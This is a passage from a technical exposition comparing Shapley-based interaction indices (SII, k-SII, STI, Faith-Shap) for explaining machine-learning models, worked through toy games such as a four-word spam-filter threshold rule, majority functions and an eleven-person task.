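The order of a game depends on the masking as well as the model. Bordt and von Luxburg show that if a model is a sum of functions of at most $k$ features each, marginal masking produces a game of order $k$ or lower. Conditional masking guarantees this only when the features are independent. If they are correlated, it can produce an interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ even in the model $x_1+x_2$.

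Raising $k$ to the order of the game removes the disagreement, but it need not shrink gradually on the way. These are the pair scores for a pure interaction of four features:

| Index | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII | 1/3 | −1/6 | 0 |
| STI | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 3/10 | −1/5 | 0 |

At $k=3$, the pair scores of k-SII and Faith-Shap offset their scores for triples, just as main effects offset pair scores at $k=2$. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is 1/6 at $k=2$ and 1/5 at $k=3$, and disappears only at $k=4$.

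Comparing indices at different values of $k$ can therefore show differences that have nothing to do with the indices. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues study a model that outputs the parity of three random bits in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026). The model's average output is 1/2 until all three bits are known, and then it is 0 or 1, so the only interaction is a three-way coefficient of 1/2 or −1/2. They say that SII and 2-SII spread this interaction over the pairs, giving each a score of 1/4 or −1/4, while STI, Faith-Shap and higher-order k-SII give every pair zero. They conclude that such indices must either erase the interaction or project it onto pairs.

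But the pair scores are zero only when $k$ is at least 3. With $k=2$, they are 1/6 in size for STI and 1/4 for both Faith-Shap and 2-SII. With $k=3$, the efficient indices still report the interaction, as the score of the triple. Aghilar and colleagues have a point about explanations that stop at pairs, since a score of 1/4 might come from a real interaction between two bits or from a share of a three-way one, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

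The weights also limit how much two indices can differ in their scores for the same pair. With $k=2$, a group $T$ of $t>2$ features with coefficient $m(T)$ adds $m(T)/(t-1)$ to each of its pairs under SII and $2m(T)/(t(t-1))$ under STI. These amounts differ by at most a sixth of $m(T)$, when the group has three or four features. The pair scores from 2-SII and Faith-Shap differ by at most about 6% of $m(T)$. Main effects can differ by much more. The difference between 2-SII and STI is $(1/2-1/t)\,m(T)$, which approaches half of $m(T)$ as the group grows.

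Even within these limits, the indices can disagree widely, because the coefficients can be very large. A model that outputs 1 when an odd number of its ten features are present, and 0 otherwise, has a coefficient of −512 for the full group. Coefficients of opposite sign cancel in the model's output, but they may not cancel in the scores because the indices weight them differently.

### Agreement does not rule out larger interactions

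The converse of the result is false. Because 2-SII and Faith-Shap treat three-way interactions identically, they agree at $k=2$ on every game with three features, however large the three-way coefficient is. For example, both give the same values for the cross model with $c=1000$.

With four features, 2-SII and Faith-Shap agree exactly when the four-way coefficient is zero. With five or more, they can agree even when there are interactions among four or more features, because the differences those interactions cause can cancel. Suppose a model outputs 0 with up to three of its five features present, 1 with any four and 3 with all five. The coefficients are 1 for each group of four and −2 for the group of five. 2-SII and Faith-Shap both give each pair 0.5 and each main effect −0.4, while STI gives each pair 0.3 and each main effect 0.

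Matching 2-SII and Faith-Shap scores don't show that a model has only pairwise interactions. For a game with three features, STI is a better index to compare against, because its pair scores differ from those of the other two by a sixth of the three-way coefficient. For larger games, the safe check is to compute the coefficients for sets of three or more features.

### Does SII inflate interactions?

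The table for $t$ features shows the main objection Dhamdhere and colleagues raise to SII. For a product of $n$ features, SII gives each pair a score of $1/(n-1)$, and the pair scores sum to $n/2$. The output only rises from 0 to 1, so with ten features the SII pair scores sum to five times the change in output, whereas the STI total is 1 for any $n$.

The factor depends on how many features interact, so dividing all SII scores by one constant won't correct a model whose interactions involve different numbers of features. Tsai and colleagues similarly complain that scores can be hard to interpret when an index does not have to distribute a fixed amount.

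The usual reply is that SII averages a pair's discrete derivatives and was never meant to divide a total. The weights sum to 1, so a pair's score can never exceed its largest derivative. In the product of ten features, the derivative for a pair is 1 when the other eight features are present and 0 in the other 255 contexts. The weighted average is 1/9, so the score for each pair is not inflated. The total reaches 5 only because it adds 45 averages that all count the same jump in the output.

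*Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) interprets a positive SII score as a sign that two features complement each other, a negative score as a sign that they are partly redundant, and zero as no interaction "on average". *InstaSHAP* describes SII as an extension of the Shapley value made mainly by removing efficiency. That is true of the axioms, but it makes SII sound like a failed attempt to divide the prediction. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* is more neutral. It says that some contexts call for efficiency over the single features and others for efficiency over all the interaction scores.

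The reply works for SII, but it doesn't show that SII is a better average than STI or Faith-Shap at $k=2$, whose pair scores are averages of the same kind. In the product of ten features, each pair score is the weight that the index puts on the one context in which the other eight are present. This weight is 1/9 for SII, 3/55 for Faith-Shap and 1/45 for STI. The apparent inflation therefore comes from giving more weight to nearly complete inputs, and whether that is a fault depends on how much those inputs matter to the person reading the explanation.

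Faith-Shap is evidence against Dhamdhere and colleagues' suggestion that SII inflates interactions because it was not designed to be efficient. Faith-Shap is efficient, yet in the cross model it gives each pair the same score as SII, $c/2$, for the same total of $3c/2$. Efficiency forces the main effects to cancel the excess. For Faith-Shap the excess stays limited. As $t$ grows, its pair total approaches 3 and its main effects approach a total of −2.

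2-SII has no such limit, and the reply does not apply to it, because 2-SII is meant to divide the prediction. Fumagalli and colleagues describe k-SII as the only recursive way of combining SII scores that restores efficiency, so keeping SII's pair scores determines the main effects. For a product of ten features, the pair scores total 5 and the main effects total −4. For twenty features, the totals are 10 and −9, although the output still rises only from 0 to 1. A chart of 2-SII scores can therefore show large opposing bars because an interaction involves many features, even when its effect on the output is small.

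## A rule that fires when two of four features are present

For a pure interaction among several features, SII, STI and Faith-Shap give pair scores of different sizes but the same sign when $k=2$. With an ordinary threshold rule, the signs can differ too. Suppose a spam filter outputs 1 if a message contains at least two of the words "free", "winner", "urgent" and "prize", and 0 otherwise. The message being explained contains all four, and masking deletes words from it, so $v(S)$ is 1 whenever $S$ has two or more members.

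The four words are interchangeable, so by symmetry they share one main effect, and the six pairs share one score.

| Index, $k=2$ | Each main effect | Each pair | Sum of all ten scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SII and 2-SII | 0.25 | 0 | $1+0=1$ |
| STI | 0 | 1/6 | $0+1=1$ |
| Faith-Shap | 0.4 | −0.1 | $1.6-0.6=1$ |

The words reinforce each other under STI, are partly redundant under Faith-Shap, and don't interact under SII. Plain SII is efficient here only because its pair scores happen to be zero.

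### Calculating the scores

Take the pair "free" and "winner". Their discrete derivative depends only on how many of the other two words are present.

- **Neither is present.** The filter needs both "free" and "winner", so the derivative is $1-0-0+0=1$.
- **One is present.** Either "free" or "winner" is now enough, and the second adds nothing. The derivative is $1-1-1+0=-1$.
- **Both are present.** The filter has already fired, and the derivative is $1-1-1+1=0$.

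There is one coalition of size 0, two of size 1 and one of size 2. For sizes 0, 1 and 2, the weight per coalition is 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 under SII; 1/2, 1/6 and 1/6 under STI; and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3 under Faith-Shap. This table gives the total for each size, which doubles the weight for size 1.

| Other words present | 0 | 1 | 2 | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete derivative | +1 | −1 | 0 | |
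| SII and 2-SII | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | $1/3-1/3=0$ |
| STI | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | $1/2-1/3=1/6$ |
| Faith-Shap | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | $0.3-0.4=-0.1$ |

All three indices average the same three numbers. STI gives more weight to the context where both words are needed for the rule to fire, and Faith-Shap gives more weight to the contexts where one word makes the other redundant.

In STI, a word's main effect is the effect of adding it to a fully masked message, which is 0. In 2-SII, it equals the word's Shapley value, 1/4, because the pair scores are all 0. The Faith-Shap pair scores total −0.6, so the four main effects must total 1.6, or 0.4 each, for all the scores to sum to 1.

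The Möbius coefficients provide a separate check. They are 0 for each word, 1 for each pair, −2 for each group of three and 3 for all four, and $6-8+3=1$. Each pair belongs to two groups of three and to the group of four, so its scores are

$$\text{SII: } 1+2\cdot\tfrac{-2}{2}+\tfrac33=0,\qquad \text{STI: } 1+2\cdot\tfrac{-2}{3}+\tfrac36=\tfrac16,$$

$$\text{Faith-Shap: } 1+2\cdot\tfrac{-2}{2}+3\cdot\tfrac{3}{10}=-\tfrac1{10}.$$

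SII and Faith-Shap differ by 0.1 for each pair, and the whole gap comes from the four-way coefficient. SII assigns each pair a third of that coefficient, while Faith-Shap assigns three tenths.

The negative Faith-Shap score makes sense as part of a regression. The model's output is 0 with one word present, jumps to 1 with two, and then stops rising. With one, two and three words present, the Faith-Shap scores add up to 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, a curve that flattens because the pair score is negative. The 2-SII scores add up to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which is a straight line. The STI scores add up to 0, 0.17 and 0.5, which is exact for one word but far too low for two or three.

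### Which masked inputs each index favours

The weights come from a general formula. Suppose each of the other two words is present independently with probability $x$. The expected derivative for "free" and "winner" is then

$$(1-x)^2-2x(1-x)=(1-x)(1-3x),$$

which is positive when $x$ is below 1/3 and negative between 1/3 and 1. A pair score is an average of this curve, and its sign depends on where the index puts its weight.

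For any game, let $g(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ be the expected output when feature $i$ is present with probability $x_i$, independently of the others. Game theorists call $g$ the multilinear extension of $v$. Its partial derivative with respect to the features in $S$, written $\Delta_S g$, is the expected discrete derivative of $S$. Setting all the probabilities equal to $x$ gives a point on the diagonal of the $n$-dimensional unit cube, and the score of a group of $k$ features is an integral along that diagonal:

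$$I(S)=\int_0^1 f(x)\,\Delta_S g(x,\dots,x)\,dx.$$

The three indices differ only in the density $f$, which is a beta density for each. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens derive the integral for SII in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, Dhamdhere and colleagues derive it for STI, and Tsai and colleagues derive it for Faith-Shap.

| Index | Density $f(x)$ for groups of $k$ features | Name | Average share of the other features present |
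|---|---|---|---|
| SII and k-SII | $1$ | Beta(1, 1) | $1/2$ |
| STI | $k(1-x)^{k-1}$ | Beta(1, $k$) | $1/(k+1)$ |
| Faith-Shap | $\frac{(2k-1)!}{((k-1)!)^2}\,x^{k-1}(1-x)^{k-1}$ | Beta($k$, $k$) | $1/2$ |

To recover the total weight on coalitions of size $t$, multiply $f(x)$ by the probability that exactly $t$ of the other $n-k$ features are present, and integrate:

$$\binom{n-k}{t}\int_0^1 x^t(1-x)^{n-k-t}f(x)\,dx.$$

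For STI with four words and $t=0$, this is $\int_0^1 2(1-x)^3\,dx=1/2$, as in the earlier table.

SII gives every coalition size the same total weight and splits it equally among the coalitions of that size. STI gives more weight to heavily masked inputs, and Faith-Shap to half-masked ones. With ten features and $k=2$, the context where the other eight are all absent has a weight of 1/5 under STI, 1/9 under SII and 3/55 under Faith-Shap. Faith-Shap gives the contexts with four of the eight present a combined weight of 5/33.

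Raising $k$ shifts the top-order STI weight toward contexts with fewer of the other features present and concentrates the Faith-Shap density more closely around one half. At $k=4$, the STI contexts contain only a fifth of the other features on average. The SII density stays flat.

*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to indices that score single features, explains that such weights reflect an assumption about which coalitions are more likely or more relevant. The same is true for pairs, although the arguments for SII, STI and Faith-Shap rest on axioms, not on claims about which words tend to be missing from messages.

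Other densities give other indices. *Approximations of Lovász extensions and their induced interaction index* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2007) restates a theorem by Fujimoto and colleagues. If an index averages discrete derivatives with nonnegative weights that depend only on size, and uses the same rule for games with any number of features, then for each group size exactly one probability distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 produces its weights. The paper also introduces an index with a Beta(3, 3) density for pairs, which gives "free" and "winner" a score of −1/7. The Banzhaf interaction index puts all its weight at $x=1/2$ and gives them −1/4.

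The chaining index has the density $2x$ for pairs, which is the STI density reversed. Its weights on the three coalition sizes, from smallest to largest, are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so the pair's score is −1/6, the opposite of its STI score. The signs differ because STI gives the most weight to nearly empty messages, while the chaining index gives the most weight to nearly complete ones, which makes the pair look redundant.

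### When the sign can change

A top-order score is an average of derivatives across contexts, with nonnegative weights, so a pair whose derivative is never negative can't get a negative score from any index of this kind. Fujimoto and colleagues describe a class of games, called $k$-monotone, in which no group of two to $k$ features ever has a negative derivative. The spam filter isn't in that class, because its pairs have a derivative of −1 when one other word is present.

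If two indices, computed exactly on the same game, give a pair scores of opposite sign at $k=2$, the two features must reinforce each other in some contexts and interfere with each other in others. Some interaction must also involve more than two features, because the indices agree on any game of order 2. An auditor who sees such a reversal can list the pair's derivatives by coalition size, which for the filter are +1, −1 and 0. The converse doesn't hold, because two indices can both give positive scores to a pair whose derivative changes sign.

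Main effects lack this guarantee. They are also weighted sums, in their case of the effect of adding one word, but some of the weights can be negative.

| Other words present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of adding a word | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| 2-SII | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| STI | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

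Each row of weights sums to 1. Adding a word changes the filter's output only when exactly one other word is present, so the main effect is the weight in the column for one other word. The negative weights in the last column are the main effects that 2-SII and Faith-Shap assign in a pure interaction of four features.

### Changing the threshold

The filter could require a different number of words. The table lists the main effect, then the pair score, for each of the four possible rules.

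| Words needed | 2-SII | STI | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75, −1/3 | 1, −1/2 | 0.7, −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.25, 0 | 0, 1/6 | 0.4, −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.25, 0 | 0, 1/6 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| 4 | −0.25, 1/3 | 0, 1/6 | −0.2, 0.3 |

STI gives the same scores for thresholds of two, three and four. A word has no effect alone under any of these rules, so the main effects are zero and, by efficiency, the six pairs share the output of 1 equally. Faith-Shap's pair score, by contrast, rises steadily as the threshold increases.

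2-SII gives the same scores for two words as for three, because many terms in SII cancel. The derivative for words $i$ and $j$ is the change in the effect of $i$ when $j$ joins. SII gives equal weight to every coalition size, so when we add up all the pair scores involving $i$, the intermediate steps drop out:

$$\sum_{j\neq i}\text{SII}(\{i,j\})=\bigl[v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})\bigr]-\bigl[v(\{i\})-v(\emptyset)\bigr].$$

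This is the effect of adding $i$ last, minus the effect of adding it first. For a threshold of two or three, both effects are zero. The pair scores are equal by symmetry, so each is zero. The formula holds for every game, so the total of a feature's SII pair scores shows only how its effect differs between an empty input and a full one. Individual pairs can still have large scores of opposite sign.

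For a rule of this kind, scoring the number of features present is more informative than any of the pair scores. Naudot and colleagues suggest this approach, which ignores which features are present, for systems that need enough supporting evidence before they approve a decision, such as flagging a transaction as legitimate. Their cardinality-based Shapley value is the average change in output as the coalition grows from $c-1$ to $c$ features. For the original filter, the values for one to four words are 0, 1, 0 and 0, which sum to 1 and show the threshold directly. But they would not show whether the filter relied on some words more than others.

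### The majority function

Dhamdhere and colleagues use a family of threshold rules to argue against SII. Their majority function outputs 1 when at least half of the features are present, so with four features it is the spam filter. With three features, it requires two, so the derivative for a pair is +1 if the third feature is absent and −1 if it is present.

STI weights these contexts 2/3 and 1/3, so each pair scores 1/3 and each main effect is 0. SII, 2-SII and Faith-Shap weight them equally, so each pair scores 0 and each main effect is 1/3. STI therefore attributes the three-feature vote entirely to interactions, while 2-SII and Faith-Shap attribute it entirely to main effects.

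Dhamdhere and colleagues think STI is right. No single feature can produce a majority, so they find it reasonable that majority functions are "all about interaction". They call SII's pair scores of zero unexpected and its score of −2 for all three features together unintuitive.

Their other objection is to the total of the SII scores over groups of every size. They report that this total diverges and alternates in sign as features are added, although the function's output never exceeds 1. Including single features, the total is −1 for three features, 2 for four, 7 for five, −8 for six and −33 for seven, so the sign changes after every second feature.

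They add that for any fixed number of features, all the scores for groups of two or more have the same sign, so the alternation can't come from scores cancelling. This is true of the nonzero scores for three, five and seven features, but not for four, where each group of three scores −1/2 and the group of four scores +3.

They conclude that SII is unstable and requires comparing $2^n$ numbers, while pairwise STI gives some insight from about $n^2$. Tsai and colleagues repeat the point about diverging totals when they argue against SII.

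### A reply on behalf of SII

A defender of SII can argue that a score of zero means a pair's interactions balance out across contexts, and that it is a mistake to read it as "these features never interact". In a majority vote among three, two voters need each other if the third votes no, which is an interaction of +1. Either is enough if the third votes yes, which is an interaction of −1. SII gives both situations the same weight, so the average is zero.

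Faith-Shap, which is efficient, also gives zero for majority functions with any odd number of features from three upwards, so SII's lack of efficiency doesn't explain the zero. In these games, the expected derivative at $x$ is the negative of the one at $1-x$, so any density symmetric around one half gives zero. STI gives a nonzero value only because its density is asymmetric.

k-SII, STI and Faith-Shap also give the three features a score of −2 when $k=3$, because −2 is the group's Möbius coefficient. STI then gives each pair 1, so its scores sum to $3-2=1$. With seven features, the coefficient of the full group is −20, and STI gives that score too at $k=7$. Large scores with alternating signs therefore come from the majority function itself. Dhamdhere and colleagues see them only under SII because they compare SII at every order with STI at $k=2$.

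The total still grows without limit under SII and stays at 1 under STI, but, as with products of features, SII isn't dividing a total. Grabisch and colleagues prove that the SII scores for all groups, including the empty one, contain enough information to recover the game exactly. The recovery uses weights based on the Bernoulli numbers, the same ones that appear in k-SII. For the three-feature majority, the Möbius coefficient of a pair is its SII score minus half the score of the triple:

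$$0-\tfrac12(-2)=1.$$

The two numbers that Dhamdhere and colleagues find strangest are the ones needed to recover the interaction they expected to see.

This answers the objection about instability, but it doesn't help someone who has only the scores for single features and pairs. Consider a model that adds 1/3 for every feature present. At $k=2$, SII, 2-SII and Faith-Shap give it the same scores as the three-feature majority, even though only the majority has interactions. STI gives these two models different scores, but it gives the majority the same scores as a rule that requires all three features. At $k=3$, each of the four indices distinguishes all three models, because the triple's score is 0 for the additive model, −2 for the majority and 1 for the rule that requires all three features.

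## An eleven-person task with diminishing returns

The spam filter needed two words to fire and gained nothing from a third. Tsai and colleagues compare the indices on a game with the same threshold, but with a payoff that keeps changing after it. Eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1 unit, and each pair has a probability $p$ of not cooperating, which lowers the payoff by $p$. For a team $S$ of $s$ people,

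$$v(S)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s\le 1,\\[2pt] s-p\,\dfrac{s(s-1)}{2} & \text{if } s\ge 2.\end{cases}$$

With $p=0.1$, five people produce 4 units, which is 5 minus 0.1 for each of the ten pairs. Each additional person adds less, until the eleventh adds nothing and the full team produces 5.5. With $p=0.2$, output peaks at 3 for teams of five or six and falls to zero for the full team.

Before computing anything, Tsai and colleagues say that a good explanation with $k=2$ should give each person a main effect of about 1 and each pair a score of about $-p$.

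### The pair scores

The discrete derivative for two people depends on how many others are already on the team.

- **Nobody else.** Neither person produces anything alone, but together they produce $2-p$, so the derivative is $2-p$.
- **One other.** Either person would complete a working pair, so the derivative is $(3-3p)-2(2-p)+0=-1-p$.
- **Two or more others.** The threshold no longer matters, and the derivative is $-p$.

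A pair's score is therefore $-p$, plus twice the weight the index gives to the first context, minus the total weight it gives to the contexts with one other person. The weights come from the densities in the previous section.

| Index, $k=2$ | Weight with nobody else | Weight with one other | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SII and 2-SII | 1/10 | 1/10 | $0.1-p$ |
| STI | 2/11 | 9/55 | $0.2-p$ |
| Faith-Shap | 1/22 | 9/110 | $1/110-p$ |

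SII and STI have opposite signs when $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.2. At $p=0.15$, SII gives each pair −0.05, STI gives it +0.05, and Faith-Shap gives it −0.14. Faith-Shap is negative when $p$ exceeds 0.009, so it also has the opposite sign to SII for most values of $p$ below 0.1.

The derivative is exactly $-p$ in 502 of a pair's 512 possible contexts, so the indices disagree only because of the other ten. The disagreement shrinks as the group grows, because for $n$ people the amounts added to $-p$ are $1/(n-1)$ for SII, $2/(n-1)$ for STI and $12/(n^3-n)$ for Faith-Shap. With 101 people they would be 0.01, 0.02 and about 0.00001.

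### The published scores, with 2-SII added

Tsai and colleagues tabulate the scores for $p=0.1$, where the SII pair scores are zero, and $p=0.2$, where the STI pair scores are zero. They include plain SII but not 2-SII, the version meant to do the same job as Faith-Shap. Each person's 2-SII main effect is their Shapley value, $1-5p$, minus half the sum of their ten SII pair scores, $5(0.1-p)$. This equals 0.5 for every $p$.

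| Index, $k=2$ | Main effect, $p=0.1$ | Pair, $p=0.1$ | Main effect, $p=0.2$ | Pair, $p=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SII | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 2-SII (added) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| STI | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.09 | 0.95 | −0.19 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.51 | −0.11 | 0.01 | −0.21 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08 | −0.11 | 1.08 | −0.21 |

Faith-Shap comes close to the expected 1 and $-p$ in both games. The missing row matters most at $p=0.2$, where plain SII gives every person zero and every pair a negative score. Anyone who added these scores would conclude that the task can only lose money. 2-SII corrects the main effects to 0.5, and its scores sum to zero, the correct total.

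At $p=0.2$ every STI score is zero, just as it would be for a task that never produced anything. The main effects are zero because nobody produces anything alone. Efficiency then requires the 55 pair scores to sum to the payoff of the full team, which is also zero, and symmetry makes them equal. The payoffs of teams of two to ten people don't affect the scores.

That last step works only if the players are interchangeable. If they differed, the intermediate payoffs would affect how STI divided the total among the pairs, but not the total itself, which depends only on the payoffs of the empty team, the one-person teams and the full team.

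### Adding the scores back up

An efficient explanation has to match the prediction for the full input. A harder test, as with the spam filter, is whether the scores inside each smaller coalition add up to that coalition's payoff. For a team of five at $p=0.1$, Faith-Shap gives five main effects of 0.955 and ten pair scores of −0.091, which add up to 3.86, compared with a true payoff of 4.

| People on the team, $p=0.1$ | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
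|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True payoff | 0 | 1.9 | 4 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | 1.82 | 3.86 | 5.09 | 5.45 | 5.5 |
| 2-SII | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 5 | 5.5 |
| STI | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

For every team of two to ten people, all three sums are too low. The shortfall is $s(11-s)$ times 1/220 for Faith-Shap, 1/20 for 2-SII and 1/10 for STI, and it doesn't depend on $p$. So the STI error is 22 times the Faith-Shap error at each of these sizes. For a team of one, the order of the errors is reversed, and only STI gives the true value of 0.

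The 2-SII row is a straight line because its pair scores are zero at $p=0.1$, so it does no better than ordinary Shapley values. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, give a formula that shows what the pair scores contribute in general:

$$\hat v_2(T)=\sum_{i\in T}\phi_i-\tfrac12\sum_{\substack{\{i,j\}\\ \text{split by } T}}\text{SII}(\{i,j\}).$$

The reconstruction starts from the Shapley values and subtracts half the SII score of each pair that has one member inside the coalition and one outside. At $p=0.2$ the Shapley values are all zero. A coalition of five has 30 such pairs, each with a score of −0.1, so the reconstructed payoff is 1.5, while the true payoff is 3.

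### The dispute over STI's main effects

On a conference poster, Tsai and colleagues criticize the interaction distribution axiom for "impoverished lower-order interaction attribution". With $k=2$, STI measures a person's main effect only when nobody else is there. Tsai and colleagues accept that a main effect of zero may look right for a task that needs two people. But at $p=0.1$, the second person on a team adds 1.9 units and the third adds 0.8. Tsai and colleagues want the main effect to account for such contributions, as the Shapley value does.

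They also argue that the pair scores are distorted, because a single number per pair can't reproduce both the jump at two people and the decline afterwards. At $p=0.1$ the pair score is positive, at 0.1, which suggests that people work better together, although every pair loses 0.1 when two or more others are present.

The reply is that Dhamdhere and colleagues intend the axiom to make a score below order $k$ capture only interactions of its own size. In this game the Möbius coefficient is 0 for a single person and $2-p$ for a pair. For every larger group of $t$ people it is $(-1)^t\,t$, which gives −3, +4, −5 and so on, up to −11 for the whole team. Since pairs keep their own coefficients, the Faith-Shap main effect of 0.95 comes entirely from shares in the interactions among three or more people. It does not mean that one person working alone would produce about 1 unit.

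The average amount that a person adds is the Shapley value, 0.5, not the Faith-Shap score of 0.95. The Faith-Shap scores are better read together, as a fitted curve in which a person adds 0.95 minus 0.09 for each colleague already present. This curve describes the larger teams well. The STI main effect describes the one-person team exactly, and information about larger teams appears only in the pair scores.

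Each index follows from a different set of requirements, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) conclude in *Distributing Synergy Functions* that researchers have to identify their goals and contexts when choosing a method. STI gives the right answer about whether anyone can do the task alone, but it is a poor guide to whether to add a person to a team of five, and the defence of its main effects does not justify its pair scores.

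### What Faith-Shap fits best

Faith-Shap does far better than the other indices on the reconstruction test here, but the test closely resembles Faith-Shap's own definition. The game is simple enough that we can see how much of the result depends on the weighting.

Because the people are interchangeable, an efficient explanation with $k=2$ has only one free number. Call it $c$. The scores must then be

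$$\text{main effect}=1-10c,\qquad \text{pair score}=2c-p,$$

and the reconstruction is too low by $c\,s(11-s)$ for every team of two to ten people and too high by $1-10c$ for a team of one. STI has $c=1/10$, 2-SII has $c=1/20$ and Faith-Shap has $c=1/220$.

Setting $c=0$ gives main effects of exactly 1 and pair scores of exactly $-p$, the scores that Tsai and colleagues wanted. This explanation is efficient and reproduces the values of 2,037 of the 2,048 coalitions exactly. It is wrong only for the eleven one-person coalitions, by 1 unit each.

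Faith-Shap gives a slightly different answer because its kernel puts 126 times as much weight on a one-person team as on a team of five. With these weights, the total squared error is

$$2100\,c^2+(1-10c)^2,$$

which is smallest at $c=1/220$. The minimum is 0.955, and the error at $c=0$ is 1, so the gain is small. If every coalition counts equally, the total squared error is 42.6 for Faith-Shap and 11 for $c=0$. Faith-Shap is then almost four times worse than the simple explanation its inventors had in mind.

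The kernel is easy to confuse with the Beta density of the previous section, which describes how Faith-Shap averages a pair's derivatives and gives more weight to half-masked contexts. The kernel instead weights the errors of the reconstruction. It gives more weight to nearly empty and nearly complete inputs, so an auditor who wants a good fit on half-masked inputs can't assume that Faith-Shap provides the best one.

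Other weightings lead to the other indices. If only one-person teams matter, the best choice is $c=1/10$, which is STI. If only one-person and ten-person teams matter, and they matter equally, the error to minimize is $(1-10c)^2+(10c)^2$, and the best choice is $c=1/20$, which is 2-SII. The STI result relies on the symmetry of this game, but the 2-SII result is an instance of a theorem. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that in any game with at least four players, the SII pair scores solve their own weighted least-squares problem. This means fixing the Shapley values first and then fitting the pair scores to what remains, with weights that grow without limit for coalitions of one player and of all but one.

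This is consistent with the uniqueness theorem for Faith-Shap, which covers regressions that fit all the scores together and give every partly masked input a finite weight. But it means that "best approximation" is a weak argument for one index over another unless we specify which coalitions must be approximated well. For groups of three or more, Fumagalli and colleagues have only a numerically checked conjecture that covers some of the coalitions.

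They also list two disadvantages of Faith-Shap. One is that its scores depend on $k$, which makes explanations of different orders hard to relate. In the task with $p=0.1$, the dependence is strong:

| Faith-Shap, $p=0.1$ | Main effect | Pair score |
|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | 0.5 | |
| $k=2$ | 0.95 | −0.091 |
| $k=3$ | 0.80 | +0.003 |
| $k=11$ | 0 | 1.9 |

The pair score of about $-p$ is specific to $k=2$. It changes sign once the explanation also scores groups of three, and at $k=11$ the main effect is zero, as it is under STI from $k=2$ onwards. Plain SII's scores don't change with $k$, which Fumagalli and colleagues count in its favour. 2-SII and STI scores also change with $k$, so this dependence is an objection to efficient indices in general.

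The other disadvantage is the lack of a general formula in discrete derivatives for the lower-order scores, which makes their meaning less clear. For main effects at $k=2$, the Möbius formula is simple enough to give the weights. With eleven people, the total weight on the contexts with $t$ others present is

$$\frac{7-t}{22}.$$

This weight falls from 7/22 when nobody else is there to zero with seven others, and it is negative with eight or more. As with the spam filter, the main effect is not a true average, and it goes down when a person's contribution to a nearly complete team goes up. Tsai and colleagues are right that Faith-Shap takes account of larger coalitions, which STI ignores, but it gives some of them negative weight. The score is hard to interpret except as a coefficient in a fitted curve.

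### The wind-turbine game

The second game is meant to have increasing returns. A family of eleven owns one wind turbine, and each member can decide whether to manage one. A turbine earns 3 units. Building $x$ turbines costs $x+2\ln(x+1)$, so each additional turbine is cheaper than the last. If exactly one member takes part, nothing has to be built. The payoff is therefore 0 for nobody, 3 for one member and

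$$v(S)=3s-\bigl(s+2\ln(s+1)\bigr)$$

for $s\ge 2$. Tsai and colleagues expect a positive interaction because the marginal cost is falling. The table again includes 2-SII, which they leave out.

| Index, $k=2$ | Main effect | Pair score |
|---|---|---|
| SII | 1.55 | −0.12 |
| 2-SII (added) | 2.14 | −0.12 |
| STI | 3 | −0.29 |
| Faith-Shap | 1.20 | +0.07 |

Both Banzhaf-type indices give the pair +0.09. Tsai and colleagues read the Faith-Shap scores as 1.20 units of revenue for each member who joins, plus 0.07 for each pair of members who join. They treat the negative scores from SII and STI as a failure to detect the cooperation.

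But returns increase only from the third member onwards. The first member adds 3 units, and the second reduces the payoff to 1.80 because the family now pays to build both turbines. Each later member adds more than the one before, from 1.42 for the third to 1.83 for the eleventh. The derivative for a pair is −4.20 with nobody else present, +2.62 with one other member, and between 0.02 and 0.13 with two or more.

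SII gives all ten context sizes the same weight, so the single value of −4.20 outweighs the rest. STI gives that context even more weight. Faith-Shap gives it a weight of only 1/22, so the positive values outweigh it. The negative scores are correct averages that reflect a real loss from the exception for the first turbine. Whether they mislead depends on whether the reader cares about that exception. An auditor who looked at the derivatives by team size would find the early loss and the later gains, but no single pair score can show both.

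### Three slips in the paper

The paper contains three errors that affect anyone recomputing these games from it. One of them does not appear in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* version.

The first is a sign error in the wind-turbine payoff, which the preprint prints as $3|S|-(|S|-2\log(|S|+1))$, with a minus before the logarithm, although the cost in the text has a plus. The journal version appears to have the same formula. The published scores match the plus sign, which makes the full payoff $22-2\ln 12=17.03$ and gives the tabulated Shapley value of 1.55. With the minus, each member would get 2.45, the cost of each additional turbine would rise instead of fall, and the Faith-Shap pair score would turn negative, at about −0.09.

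The preprint also mistakenly lists only Faith-Banzhaf and the Banzhaf interaction index as capturing the positive effect, although its own table gives Faith-Shap a score of +0.07. Tsai and colleagues added Faith-Shap in the journal version.

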